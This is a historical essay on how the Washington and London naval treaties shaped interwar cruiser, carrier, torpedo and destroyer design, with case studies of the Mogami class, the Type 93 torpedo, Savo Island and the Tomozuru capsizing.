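The Americans also needed range, but they placed less emphasis on patrolling and more on guns, because they expected these ships to scout for the battle fleet and thought they might have to fight enemy cruisers far from a dockyard. The *Pensacola* carried ten guns, compared with eight on a Kent.

Japan wanted cruisers that could break through the screen around the American battleships, so it gave the Myoko class ten guns, heavy torpedoes and very high speed. The ships' original guns were slightly under 8 inches, and the navy later replaced them with full 8-inch guns. Of the classes in the table, only the Japanese one seems to have avoided a serious sacrifice, partly because its ships weighed more than Japan declared.

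France and Italy were preparing to fight each other in the Mediterranean. Engvig explains in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that France expected to bring colonial troops from North Africa in a war and needed to keep that route open. It also planned to raid Italian sea routes with groups of fast ships. The *Duquesne* and its sister could reach 34 knots but had almost no protection. This made some sense for a raider that could choose when to fight, but much less for an escort that could not leave its slow transports and run.

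Italy's first treaty cruisers, the Trento class, were also built for speed. In the Zara class, the Italians gave up about three knots and roughly doubled the thickness of the belt. Their ships operated close to home and carried less than half as much oil as a Kent, so their hulls could be smaller. A *Zara* was safe from 8-inch shells between about 17,000 and 25,000 yards, according to the American penetration figures.

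Between 1924 and 1931, French and Italian designers both gave up speed for armour because neither navy could build a bigger cruiser than the other. Engvig describes France's four Suffren-class ships as slower and better protected than the *Duquesne*, though still inadequately armoured. The last French treaty cruiser, the *Algérie*, had a 4.3-inch armour belt and a speed of 31 knots. Engvig rates it and the Italian Zaras among the best ships of their generation.

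### From *Pensacola* to *New Orleans*

American cruisers best show how much a navy could improve its ships under the 10,000-ton limit, because most of the early ones were well below it. The US Navy laid down the *Pensacola* in 1926 and the first ship of the New Orleans class in 1930. Both designs had engines of 107,000 horsepower and a speed of about 32.5 knots. The New Orleans class had nine guns instead of ten, but its belts were up to 5 inches thick and its armoured decks 2.25 inches. The front plates of its turrets were about 8 inches thick, compared with 2.5 inches in the *Pensacola*.

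The *Pensacola* had not been safe from 8-inch shells at any distance. By NavWeaps' figures, a New Orleans-class ship was safe from a square hit only between about 19,500 and 22,500 yards, though the safe band would have been wider against shells striking at an angle.

Most of the weight for this came from tonnage that the first ships had left unused. A newspaper report of the early 1930s, *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, put the first eight American treaty cruisers, which senior officers called "tin clads", at about 1,000 tons each below the limit. The designers had left a large margin because they feared that a finished ship might exceed 10,000 tons. The navy had also paid builders bonuses for saving weight, so they used aluminium and other light metals and far more electric welding than before. Welding saved weight because it joined plates without overlaps or thousands of rivets.

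These savings made up most of the unused tonnage. The builders saved more weight than the designers had expected, but too late to add armour to those ships. The navy also could not use the tonnage later to build an extra heavy cruiser, because the 1930 treaty allowed only eighteen. The designers of the later classes knew what the hull would weigh and could plan to use the saved weight from the start. In the reconstructed budget, an extra inch and a half of belt armour, an extra inch of deck armour and the heavier turrets add about 650 tons, so most of the improvement fits within the unused 900 or 1,000 tons.

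Other changes helped:

- **Fewer guns.** Three triple mountings of the old type weighed about 125 tons less than the *Pensacola*'s two twins and two triples.
- **A shorter armoured length.** The New Orleans class was about 12 feet shorter than the class of 1928. The designers kept the thick belt to the machinery and protected the magazines separately. Each foot of length they did not have to cover with a 5-inch belt and a 2.25-inch deck saved about 4.6 tons.
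- **Lighter guns.** The American 8-inch gun of the 1920s weighed 30 tons, which NavWeaps finds hard to explain, and the early Japanese gun only 17.6. Some later ships of the New Orleans class received a much lighter gun, which reduced the weight of their turrets.
- **No torpedo tubes.** The navy removed them from the older cruisers and left them out of the new ones.

Lighter machinery probably mattered less between these two classes than in later ships. At 107,000 horsepower, saving one pound per horsepower would free 48 tons, so even a good improvement in the engines could not have matched the tonnage the first ships left unused.

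Cruisers therefore gained fighting value even though the tonnage limit stayed the same, but not all of the improvement came from more efficient design. The *Pensacola* did not use its full allowance. If it had, it would have been a better ship in 1930, and the progress to the New Orleans class would look smaller.

### Efficiency and excess weight

The same budget gives a rough test of the foreign designs. The *Zara* had smaller engines than the *Pensacola* and two fewer guns, which by American weights would have saved about 400 tons. But its belt and deck armor needed nearly 800 tons more than the reconstructed American ship's. A shorter, lighter hull could have made up some of the difference, but the Italian ships were well above 10,000 tons.

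The *Myoko* was three knots faster than the *Pensacola* and had the same number of guns. At the rate implied by the 1921 sketches, the extra speed would add at least 750 tons. The lighter Japanese guns saved about 125 tons. Japanese designers also made the design more efficient by using the armour as part of the hull's structure. The ship still exceeded the limit, so a comparison based on declared tonnage overstates how efficient the design was.

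Even the British ships later exceeded 10,000 tons. Between 1935 and 1938 the navy rebuilt the Kents with more armour and better anti-aircraft guns. According to *Allied Warships*, the changes shortly before the war brought them to 10,300 tons. The ships had started only 130 to 250 tons below the limit, so they had little room for new armour.

The *Algérie* is better evidence of what a good designer could do by the early 1930s, because it stayed close to 10,000 tons. It had eight guns and an armor belt more than four inches thick, but it was three knots slower than the *Duquesne*. Saving weight eased the trade-offs between armor, guns and speed, but a ship that seemed to avoid them altogether was probably over the limit.

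### What no clause limited

Two ships of the same declared size could also differ in accuracy, which had little to do with weight. NavWeaps reports that the early American treaty cruisers sometimes scattered a full salvo over 2,000 yards because all the guns in a turret lay close together in a single cradle, and the shells did not always seat properly in the barrel and left it too fast. The navy investigated in 1933 at Manila Bay with help from the army's coast artillery, then reduced the muzzle velocity and relined the barrels. These changes probably improved the ships' chances in a gunfight more than another gun would have, and they needed no extra tonnage.

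The treaties did not limit training, or the fire control (the instruments and calculations used to aim the guns) on the ships that navies kept. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, describes how Japan prepared to fight at night, with better optical instruments, float planes for scouting and lookouts chosen for their night vision. Its crews held realistic exercises despite the danger, and fired live torpedoes at target ships. The US Navy had cut back its night training after seven destroyers ran aground during a high-speed exercise in September 1923.

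Torpedoes were Japan's most important unrestricted weapon. The treaties limited the calibre of a cruiser's guns but not the size, number or range of its torpedoes. In 1931 a Naval Institute writer warned that treaty cruisers were now large enough to be worth a torpedo and "must watch as anxiously as any battleship" for torpedoes. Every Japanese heavy cruiser carried them, while the US Navy had begun to think its cruisers could do without them.

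### The Type 93 torpedo

An ordinary torpedo of the 1920s burned kerosene in compressed air. Nearly four fifths of that air was nitrogen, which took up space and added weight without helping the fuel burn, and left a trail of bubbles that a lookout could see. A torpedo of the same size that used pure oxygen could carry much more fuel and explosive and leave hardly any trail.

Engineers in several countries understood this, but pure oxygen is dangerous near oil. Milford describes the Japanese solution in *Imperial Japanese Navy Torpedoes Part II*. The Japanese had tried oxygen-enriched air in 1916 but gave it up after explosions. They resumed their experiments in 1928, when Japanese officers at an English torpedo factory reported, correctly, that the new British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* had torpedoes that used enriched air. The worst danger came when the engine started, so the designers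 started it on ordinary air and then switched to oxygen. They tested the pure-oxygen torpedo successfully in 1933, and the navy adopted it in 1935 as the Type 93. The Myoko class received it from 1938.

The Type 93 torpedo was 24 inches in diameter and weighed 2.7 metric tons. Milford calculates that its 299 kilograms of oxygen replaced 1,495 kilograms of air, saving more than a ton. The torpedo carried 490 kilograms of explosive 20,000 metres at about 49 knots, and according to NavWeaps it could run 40,000 metres at a slower setting. The Americans normally fired their torpedoes within five nautical miles, or about 9,000 metres.

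The Type 93 torpedo was powerful for its weight. A Japanese heavy cruiser usually carried twenty-four, including reloads. Together they weighed about 64 tons, a fifth as much as an American triple turret with its ammunition, though the tubes and loading gear added to this. Japan did not have to report the torpedoes. In 1940 an informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo details of the weapon, but the US Navy's ordnance bureau dismissed them because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than its own.

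The treaty explains only part of this effort. Cox says that from the early 1920s Japanese planners wanted a way to offset American numbers, at first because of the treaty ratios. But they also knew that the United States could outbuild them, a problem they would have faced even without a treaty. Japan had laid down its first cruisers with 24-inch torpedoes in 1920 and 1921, before the Washington conference. The ratios probably made the weapon more attractive and urgent but were not the original reason for it.

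The oxygen torpedo also had faults. In the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, by Milford's count, ten of forty-three exploded early and none hit, although Cox credits torpedoes with sinking two Dutch cruisers in that battle. NavWeaps attributes the early explosions to crews who had made the fuses too sensitive while trying to ensure they went off. The torpedoes also endangered the ships that carried them. At Midway in June 1942, the crew of the cruiser *Mogami* threw its torpedoes overboard, and the ship survived heavy bombing. Its sister *Mikuma* still had its torpedoes aboard and suffered fatal damage when they exploded.

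### Savo Island

Several of these designs met in the Battle of Savo Island, on the night of 8–9 August 1942. A Japanese cruiser force surprised the American and Australian ships guarding the landings at Guadalcanal. In about 37 minutes, it destroyed four heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 men (Quantock, 2002, *Disaster at Savo Island, 1942*). Three of the lost ships, the *Astoria*, *Quincy* and *Vincennes*, were of the improved New Orleans class, and the fourth, Australia's *Canberra*, was a Kent-class cruiser.

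The Allied side was stronger on paper. Its five heavy cruisers in the action had forty-four 8-inch guns, while the five Japanese ones had thirty-four, because four of them were the small six-gun cruisers of 1922 to 1924. If the qualities designers had competed over for twenty years had decided the battle, the Japanese should have lost.

The American ships had little chance to use those qualities. They were patrolling at 10 knots, and the *Astoria*'s gunnery officer first saw the enemy at 5,500 yards. At that distance an 8-inch shell could go through more than 10 inches of armour, twice the thickness of the new belts. The southern Allied group had been under attack since 1:43, but according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal*, only the *Vincennes* had begun to call its crew to battle stations before the Japanese engaged the northern group.

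The Japanese admiral had signalled a plan that put torpedoes first, as the U.S. Navy's *Variation on a Theme* relates. How much the torpedoes contributed is harder to establish. Cox names them as the main cause of all three American losses. The navy's own damage report, the Bureau of Ships' *USS Quincy CA39, USS Astoria CA34 & USS Vincennes CA44* (1943), lists the hits its investigators could reconstruct from survivors' accounts:

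| | Known shell hits | Torpedo hits |
|---|---|---|
| *Astoria* | at least 65 | none reported |
| *Quincy* | at least 36 | two |
| *Vincennes* | 57 | one, possibly two |

On this evidence, gunfire and fire sank the *Astoria*. Shells set fire to its aircraft, boats, kerosene and paint and cut the water mains, so the crew had to fight the flames with buckets. The Bureau of Ships thought the ship could have survived the hull damage alone. The torpedoes probably hastened the sinking of the *Quincy* and *Vincennes*, which went down within an hour, but the bureau held that it was "not possible for any lightly protected vessel to absorb such punishment and survive". It also supposed that a submarine had fired the torpedoes, an understandable mistake, since the navy did not yet know the Type 93's range.

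Night training seems to have mattered most. The Japanese found their targets first and were hitting them by the fourth or fifth salvo. But one battle is not enough to separate the effect of training from that of surprise, or to show how the same ships would have fought in daylight with their crews ready. The battle also took place more than five years after the treaties expired, and both sides had modified their ships in the meantime.

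The longer record is stronger evidence. Milford counts twenty-two Allied cruisers and destroyers that Japanese surface ships sank with torpedoes, sometimes together with gunfire, seventeen of them in 1942. *Cape Esperance*, a study of an American success in a night battle that October, argues that the US Navy drew the wrong lessons from it and repeated the same tactics well into 1943, which contributed to the loss of more than a dozen ships.

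Japan's methods depended on getting close unseen, or on firing from so far away that the enemy did not expect torpedoes. Milford holds that these methods stopped working once the Americans had radar on most ships and understood how to use it. The *Quincy* already had radar at Savo, so the equipment alone was not enough. In August 1943, at Vella Gulf, American destroyers finally made a successful surprise torpedo attack at night.

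## Large light cruisers and the dividing line at 6.1 inches

The London treaty left Britain and Japan no room for more heavy cruisers, and the United States room for only a few. But a cruiser with no gun above 6.1 inches (155 millimetres) could still displace 10,000 tons. A navy could therefore keep building big cruisers, within its tonnage total, by giving them smaller guns.

The three governments closed one way around the line, though they did nothing about the size of light cruisers. Article 19 let a navy replace its old ships within a "category", which someone might have read as permission to replace an old light cruiser with a new heavy one. In notes exchanged in May and June 1930, which NavWeaps prints with the treaty, the governments agreed to replace heavy cruisers only with heavy ones and light only with light. Britain kept the right to replace some of its old 7.5-inch ships with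 light cruisers.

### The Mogami class

By retiring old ships, Japan could lawfully complete 50,955 tons of new light cruisers by the end of 1936. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, the naval staff decided to divide this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, which left 55 tons unused.

Once total tonnage was limited, a smaller cruiser saved tonnage as well as money. Japan could have built five cruisers of 10,000 tons each, or six of about 8,500. The limit also gave Japan a reason to declare a low weight, since it did not have to count any tons above the declared figure.

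The first four ships became the Mogami class. Their designers started from an improved version of the Takao class, Japan's latest heavy cruisers. The treaty had stopped Japan from building this improved version. The staff wanted armour much like the heavy cruisers', which would keep 8-inch shells out of the magazines and 6.1-inch shells out of the machinery. It also asked for fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, twelve torpedo tubes and a speed of 37 knots.

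These demands were greater than those for Japan's 10,000-ton ships, and the designers had 1,500 fewer tons to work with. They welded much of the hull to save weight, but the design still reached 9,500 tons by 1931. The builders laid the first keel that October, and Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons.

### The American and British replies

The US Navy was already considering large light cruisers in March 1932, when its General Board discussed 10,000-ton designs with twelve to sixteen 6-inch guns and a 5-inch belt, according to Navypedia. History of War's *Brooklyn Class Cruisers* says a naval attaché's March 1933 report on the *Mogami* settled the number of guns at fifteen. The navy eventually built nine of these ships, two of them to a modified design. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Brooklyn III (CL-40)* calls the class largely a response to heavily armed Japanese cruisers.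 Those cruisers do seem to have influenced the number of guns, but the Americans would probably have built a large light cruiser anyway.

The Americans still wanted cruisers with enough range for the Pacific. The treaty allowed the United States 143,500 tons of light cruisers, and the ten Omahas took up 70,500 tons of that. The remaining 73,000 tons were enough for seven ships of the maximum size.

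Britain had argued for small cruisers since Geneva and was less keen on the large light cruiser. History of War's *British Town Class Cruisers*, a review of a book by Conrad Waters, explains that the Royal Navy built its own only once it was clear that the other powers would not settle for smaller ships. Its Town class cruisers had twelve 6-inch guns in four triple turrets and a 4.5-inch belt. Navypedia describes the design of the *Southampton*, one of the first, as an answer to the *Mogami*.

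Article 20 of the London treaty allowed Britain to complete 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, besides those it was already building. This was enough for nine ships of 10,000 tons or thirteen of 7,000. According to The Naval Review's *British Town Class Cruisers*, the Admiralty limited the size of the Towns to get as many cruisers as possible from an inadequate total tonnage. The British and Japanese both tried to get an extra ship out of their allowance, but the British accepted fewer guns.

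The Americans and British were both responding to a ship that Japan could not build. An 8,500-ton cruiser with fifteen guns and a speed of 37 knots would have been far more efficient than anything they had designed. The Americans used 10,000 tons to match its guns, and the real *Mogami*, though well over its declared weight, turned out to have a dangerously weak hull.

### Was the lighter gun inferior?

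The table estimates the weight of shells that each of several cruisers could fire in a minute. The Japanese figures come from NavWeaps' pages on the 6.1-inch and 8-inch guns. The other figures assume a 100-pound shell for the 6-inch gun and a 250-pound shell for the 8-inch gun. They also assume that the 8-inch gun fired three rounds a minute, and they use the Naval Institute writer's 1931 estimate that the 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast.

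| Cruiser | Main guns | Shell, pounds | Rounds per gun per minute | Total pounds per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* as built | fifteen 6.1-inch | 123 | 5 | 9,200 |
| *Mogami* re-armed | ten 8-inch | 277 | 3–4 | 8,300–11,100 |
| *Brooklyn* | fifteen 6-inch | 100 | 6–9 | 9,000–13,500 |
| *New Orleans* | nine 8-inch | 250 | 3 | 6,800 |
| *Southampton* | twelve 6-inch | 100 | 6–9 | 7,200–10,800 |
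| *Kent* | eight 8-inch | 250 | 3 | 6,000 |

On these estimates, the American and British light cruisers could fire a greater weight of shell per minute than their own navies' heavy cruisers. The *Mogami* could fire about the same weight before its re-arming as after. Its 6.1-inch gun was supposed to fire seven rounds a minute, but the hoists could bring up only five bags of powder a minute, so the gun lost much of the usual advantage of a lighter weapon.

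Total weight matters less if the shells cannot get through the target's armour. At 16,400 yards the Japanese 8-inch shell struck with about three times the energy of the 6.1-inch, calculated from NavWeaps' weights and speeds. The 8-inch shell could pierce 4.7 inches of side armour at 19,700 yards. NavWeaps gives 4.2 inches at 16,400 yards for the 6.1-inch shell, but it pairs that figure with a striking speed twice the one in the same page's range table, so the true penetration was probably lower. A 5-inch belt like that of the New Orleans class would have stopped 8-inch shells only beyond about 19,000 yards, but 6.1-inch shells at much shorter ranges too.

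The 6.1-inch gun was slightly more accurate than the 8-inch. In 1932 the heavy cruisers *Nachi* and *Myoko* fired at an old minelayer and repeatedly dropped shells on both sides of it without hitting it, because each salvo scattered over about 380 yards. In 1938 the *Mikuma*, of the Mogami class, had a spread of 304 yards at about 21,900 yards, which NavWeaps calls much tighter than the 8-inch cruisers' shooting. By 1936, however, the navy had stiffened the hulls of the Myoko class, and those ships managed 306 to 360 yards at similar or slightly longer ranges.

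The 6-inch gun was therefore probably better against destroyers, and against cruisers at night or at short range, where either shell could penetrate the armour. The 8-inch gun was better in a long-range daylight fight between armoured cruisers. Admiral Jones's 1929 rating, which made the two guns nearly equal, looks reasonable for the ranges he had in mind, though the Japanese navy still wanted the 8-inch gun.

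### Re-arming and breakout

Between January 1939 and April 1940, Japan replaced the fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each of the four Mogami-class ships with ten 8-inch guns. This was a form of breakout, a rapid expansion beyond a limit using capacity prepared while the limit was in force.

Japan had intended the change from the beginning. NavWeaps reports that the Naval General Staff's 1930 requirements called for triple 6.1-inch turrets that the navy could replace with twin 8-inch turrets if the treaty lapsed or in an emergency. Navypedia also dates the requirement to the design stage. Neither site reproduces the original document, but NavWeaps lists Eric Lacroix and Linton Wells's detailed history of Japanese cruisers among its sources. The turret weights are also consistent with this plan. A triple 6.1-inch turret weighed about 177 tons without its rangefinder and a twin 8-inch turret weighed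 163 to 172 tons, so the exchange would not overload the ship.

The practical preparation was poorer. The triple turret turned on a wider ring than the standard 8-inch turret, so the navy had to make a special 8-inch turret to fit. The new guns were also more than two feet longer. When the second turret pointed straight ahead, its guns had to stay raised at 12 degrees or more to clear the turret in front. Crews loaded the guns at 5 degrees, so they could not reload until they had swung the turret to one side. NavWeaps concludes that the designers either had made little effort to meet the requirement or could not meet it within the tonnage.

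The conversion was not very quick either. It began two years after the treaty limits had expired, so it broke no agreement then in force. Hulls that could accept bigger guns were of limited use until factories had made the guns. The navy needed twenty new turrets for the four ships and had trouble getting enough 8-inch guns. In the 1930s, late deliveries had forced it to re-arm the *Furutaka* and *Kako* with rebored guns taken from two other cruisers.

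Japan switched the two 8,450-ton cruisers of the Tone class to 8-inch guns while they were still under construction. Workers had already built the hulls and the barbettes (the armoured cylinders under the turrets) above the armoured deck, to the width that triple turrets needed. They finished the barbettes as cones, narrowing from 18.7 feet to 16.4, so that standard 8-inch turrets would fit. With these two ships and the four Mogamis, Japan had eighteen heavy cruisers, six more than its old limit and equal to the American limit.

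The *Mogami* complied with the rule on calibre until Japan changed the guns, whatever its builders planned for it later. Article 10 required Japan to report the ship's largest gun, but not the size of its turret rings or the staff's plans for the ship. Under Article 5, a carrier "must not be designed and constructed for carrying a more powerful armament" than the rules allowed, but the treaty had no similar clause for light cruisers.

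Such a clause might have strengthened a protest if the staff's requirements had leaked, but a rival could hardly have enforced it by looking at the ship. The lawful triple turrets needed the same wide rings that later held the 8-inch turrets. The *Brooklyn* also had a large hull and five triple turrets, but the US Navy never gave it 8-inch guns.

### Ships under 600 tons

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their speed, guns or torpedoes. Japan's 1931 building plans included 1,000-ton destroyers, but it did not have enough tonnage left under its destroyer limit to build them. It cancelled them and ordered torpedo boats of under 600 tons for the same work near the Japanese coast, according to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese study of the accident. This was substitution, which means moving effort from what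 an agreement limits to something it limits less or not at all.

The new boats, the Chidori class, were to carry three 5-inch guns, in the same type of turret as full-sized destroyers, and four torpedo tubes at 30 knots. The designers used light alloys and welding to reduce the standard displacement to 527 tons on paper. But they saved most of the weight low in the ship, in the hull and engines, while the guns and other equipment sat high up.

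The builders had warning of the result. When they weighed the *Chidori* after its launch in April 1933, it was 30 tons too heavy and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trials that autumn, the boat rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the sharper turns as too dangerous. The navy added bulges to the sides, repeated the trials and accepted the boat in November.

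The third boat, the *Tomozuru*, joined the fleet in February 1934. It capsized in strong wind and heavy seas before dawn on 12 March, while returning to the port of Sasebo from a night exercise. Searchers found it floating upside down that afternoon. One hundred men died, including the captain. An inquiry under Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura found that the boat lacked stability, and the navy then reviewed all its ships and modified many of them.

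*A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru* (Kojima, 2021) suggests that the top weight was not the whole cause. Kojima reconstructed the hull's shape from surviving drawings and tested its stability with a method based on Japan's ship safety rules. The boat just passed the test on its reported course, with wind and waves coming from behind and to one side, but failed when the wind came directly from the side. Investigators had found the rudder turned 32.5 degrees after the accident, far more than a straight course should have needed. Kojima concludes that the boat had probably broached, meaning that a wave from behind had swung it side-on to the sea despite the helmsman's efforts.

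This also raises a question about the decision to steer for Sasebo in those waves, but the design was still unsafe by the standard the navy adopted afterwards. That standard required a stability index of at least 1.0, and the *Tomozuru* had 0.483. The *Chidori*, about 500 metres ahead, rolled as far as 39 degrees in the same seas and survived. A boat with more reserve stability would have had a better chance of surviving a broach.

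### The Fourth Fleet in the typhoon

On 26 September 1935, a typhoon caught the Japanese Fourth Fleet on manoeuvres about 250 miles east of northern Honshu. Waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged every ship in the storm. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, traces the failure to thin plating and the designers' assumptions about waves.

Shipbuilders normally calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high. The waves that day were about twice as steep, and the inquiry found that such waves were fairly common near Japan. The steeper waves raised the stress on the destroyers' hulls by 45 per cent amidships and 69 per cent near the bow, where the designers had saved weight with lighter framing. As the ships pitched, the deck plates wrinkled, cracked and then gave way.

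An officer had found similar wrinkles on another destroyer that July and warned that ships of this type might not be fit for the manoeuvres. His superior, fearing embarrassment, rejected the warning, and the navy strengthened only that one ship.

Kobayashi partly blames the treaties, because they encouraged Japan to put more weapons on each ship at the expense of its structure. For the two broken destroyers, this link is indirect at best. Ships of their class had been in service for seven years, so Japan had designed them before 1930. At that time, no treaty limited its total destroyer tonnage, and the limit per ship was 10,000 tons. The navy may have wanted exceptionally powerful destroyers to make up for having fewer battleships, but no tonnage limit forced it to build them so lightly.

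The link is much closer for the *Mogami*, whose designers had tried to fit a heavy cruiser's qualities into 8,500 tons. The hull had already deformed on trials, and the welded bow had been wrinkled since construction. In the typhoon the wrinkles grew and the main structure began to fail. American builders had used welding to save weight on their treaty cruisers, but Japanese yards had adopted it for highly stressed joints before they understood it well enough. After the storm, the navy went back to rivets for those joints.

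The navy had already lowered the class's superstructures and removed the planned aircraft hangars after the *Tomozuru* disaster. Now it stopped work on the last two ships, the *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, while designers revised the plans. They strengthened the hull and added large bulges for stability, which raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons and cut the speed from 37 knots to 35, according to Navypedia. The two ships entered service in October 1937, after the limits had expired. They were almost a third heavier than Japan had declared and above the old maximum for any cruiser.

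## How rivalry moved into aircraft carriers, submarines and aircraft

Japan's torpedo boats of under 600 tons were a small example of substitution. Navies did the same on a larger scale in three ways. They used spare tonnage in categories that had a limit on the total, as with aircraft carriers after 1922. They built in categories that had no such limit, such as submarines until 1930 and aircraft throughout the treaty period. They also built supply ships and passenger liners, which didn't count toward any treaty limit, so that dockyards could later convert them into warships.

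The case for substitution is stronger where a navy chose a weapon because it could not have more of another. Growth in a category the treaties did not limit does not prove substitution, because a navy might have wanted the weapon anyway. Aircraft, for example, improved so quickly between the wars that every navy would have bought more of them even without the treaties.

### Battlecruiser hulls into carriers

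Aircraft carriers were still experimental in 1922. Britain had converted the cruiser *Furious* and a merchant ship, the *Argus*, into carriers. That year Japan finished the *Hosho*, which it had designed as a carrier from the start. According to *Japan's “Carrier Revolution” in the Interwar Period* (Tsukamoto, 2016), the *Hosho* at first had only ten aircraft, which the navy used for basic training. Most major navies expected carrier aircraft to scout for the battleships and report where their shells fell.

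The Washington negotiators set generous limits for aircraft carriers, even though the weapon was untried. The American and British allowances were about a quarter of their battleship totals, and neither navy was close to using them. Under Article VIII of the Washington treaty, any carrier that existed or was under construction on 12 November 1921 counted as experimental and could be replaced at any time, rather than only after twenty years. A poor early design therefore would not tie up tonnage for long. Navies could not exchange unused carrier tonnage for battleships, so leaving it unused saved them only money.

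Carriers also became cheaper because Article IX, "in order to effect economy", let a navy make them from two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Other ships due for scrapping could not become warships again.

The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into carriers that entered service in 1927. At a declared 33,000 tons each, they together took up nearly half the American carrier allowance. That figure excluded up to 3,000 tons more per ship, which the navy claimed under a disputed reading of the treaty. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the Great Kanto Earthquake of 1923 damaged the *Amagi*'s hull, so Japan replaced it with the *Kaga*, an unfinished battleship. Japan completed the *Akagi* in 1927 and the *Kaga* in 1928, declared them at 26,900 tons each and gave each room for 60 aircraft.

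Before the conference, Japan had planned a second carrier of 13,500 tons, about half that size, but cancelled it when the treaty forced it to review its plans. Tsukamoto quotes the political scientist Emily Goldman, who thinks that without the spare hulls the carriers of this generation "in all likelihood would never have been built so large". The cancelled Japanese design supports her view. Without the treaty, Japan would probably still have built smaller carriers in the 1920s and tried to finish the big hulls as battleships and battlecruisers.

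For the rest of the decade, money limited Japanese carrier building more than the treaty did. Japan had about 27,000 tons of its allowance left. In 1925 the navy asked parliament for a carrier of that size and three aircraft transports of 10,000 tons, but had to scale the plan down because of the cost.

### The gap below 10,000 tons

Until 1930, carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward a navy's carrier tonnage limit. In 1927 Japan decided to build the *Ryujo*, a carrier of 8,000 tons, to replace an old seaplane carrier. Tsukamoto says the navy built it to get around the limit and to find out whether small carriers were useful.

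The finished *Ryujo* could carry 48 aircraft, according to Cho's *International Relations, New Technology, and Adaptation of the Military Innovation* (2017). That was six aircraft for every thousand declared tons, compared with about two for the *Akagi* as first completed. The comparison makes the *Ryujo* look better than it was, since a carrier also needs fuel, bombs, protection and room to work. But without a change in the rules, Japan could have built five such ships, carrying 240 aircraft in total, and still kept its whole allowance for larger carriers.

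The London treaty closed this gap while the *Ryujo* was still under construction. Article 3, in NavWeaps' text, redefined a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft that could take off from and land on it. Article 4 barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns above 6.1 inches, so a navy could not build a heavy cruiser and call it a small carrier.

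The same treaty allowed a hybrid, the flying-deck cruiser, which would have combined a cruiser's guns with a deck for aircraft. A navy could fit landing decks to ships making up a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without those ships counting as carriers. For the United States this came to about 80,000 tons, enough for eight large ships and equal to 60 per cent of its carrier allowance. The US Navy studied flying-deck cruisers for years but never built one.

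Japan planned to use the rest of its carrier allowance on the *Soryu* and *Hiryu*, at 10,050 tons each. Cho reports that the *Soryu*'s designers made it possible to finish the ship as either a cruiser or a carrier. The navy completed it as a carrier in 1937, when the limits no longer applied.

### Ships built for conversion

The London treaty exempted naval support ships if, among other conditions, they had no armour, torpedoes or equipment for landing aircraft and could not exceed 20 knots. Japan built several support ships that met these conditions but that a dockyard could quickly rebuild as carriers. Cho calls this the "Shadow Fleet" programme and says it also covered merchant ships.

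The best-known examples are the submarine tenders *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, which the navy turned into the carriers *Shoho* and *Zuiho* in 1940 and 1941. Each carrier could carry 30 aircraft and reach 28 knots. As tenders they added nothing to Japan's carrier strength, so the programme, like the wide turret rings of the *Mogami*, was preparation for breakout.

Merchant ships came under a different rule, Article XIV of the Washington treaty, which banned peacetime preparations in them "for the installation of warlike armaments" that would turn them into warships. The only exception was for strengthening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. The article clearly ruled out preparing a liner for bigger guns, but it was less clear on whether a shipbuilder could leave space for a hangar or aircraft lifts. The liners that became the *Hiyo* and *Junyo*, Japan's two largest such conversions, are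 not evidence either way, because builders laid them down in 1939, after the treaty had expired.

Converted ships were also poor substitutes for purpose-built carriers. By Cho's count, Japan converted nine more during the Pacific War, but they were too unstable and too weakly protected to serve as attack carriers with the main fleet.

### Submarines and large destroyers

After 1922 Japan relied more on submarines and destroyers to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific. The Japanese wanted to use submarines against battleships, while other navies thought them best suited to sinking merchant ships. Japan studied seven German submarines it had received after the First World War and developed the Kaidai type, which could exceed 20 knots on the surface. It was meant to intercept the American fleet as it left Hawaii.

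By 1930 Japan had about 70,000 tons of submarines and wanted 78,000. The London treaty allowed it 52,700, so it had to retire some boats. Its navy also worried that submarine builders would have no work, so the treaty let Japan start up to 19,200 tons of replacements early.

Before the London treaty, the only limits on a submarine's size and guns were the general ones for smaller warships. France used this freedom in the 1920s to build the *Surcouf*, a submarine of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns, the same calibre as a treaty cruiser's. The London treaty had to make an exception for the *Surcouf*, which was already afloat.

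Destroyers grew too. Japan built twenty-four of the powerful Fubuki class between 1926 and 1931, and France built destroyers of more than 2,000 tons. The London treaty limited destroyers to 1,850 tons each and let a navy use only 16 per cent of its total destroyer tonnage for ships above 1,500 tons. Japan's share for these larger ships was 16,880 tons, enough for about ten the size of the Fubuki. It could keep the ships of this size it already had but could not start more. France was not bound by this part of the treaty and could continue building large destroyers.

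The website Arms Control Wonk (2012) concludes that the Washington limits "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls the pause in battleship building a fiction. Cho's figures give this view some support. Japan built about 40 per cent of the five treaty powers' smaller warship tonnage between 1922 and 1927, and Britain built 24 per cent. But a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that after the treaty Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as Japan and the United States combined. The two counts may cover different years and types of ship, so neither is a safe basis for ranking the countries.

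Cho's annual figures for Japan alone are more useful. They appear to count completed ships, since the dates for battleships and carriers match the years those ships were finished. Most of the ships completed by 1923 would have been ordered before the treaty.

| Japanese ships completed | 1920–23 | Per year | 1924–30 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 11 | 2.8 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Destroyers | 42 | 10.5 | 35 | 5.0 |
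| Submarines | 32 | 8.0 | 34 | 4.9 |

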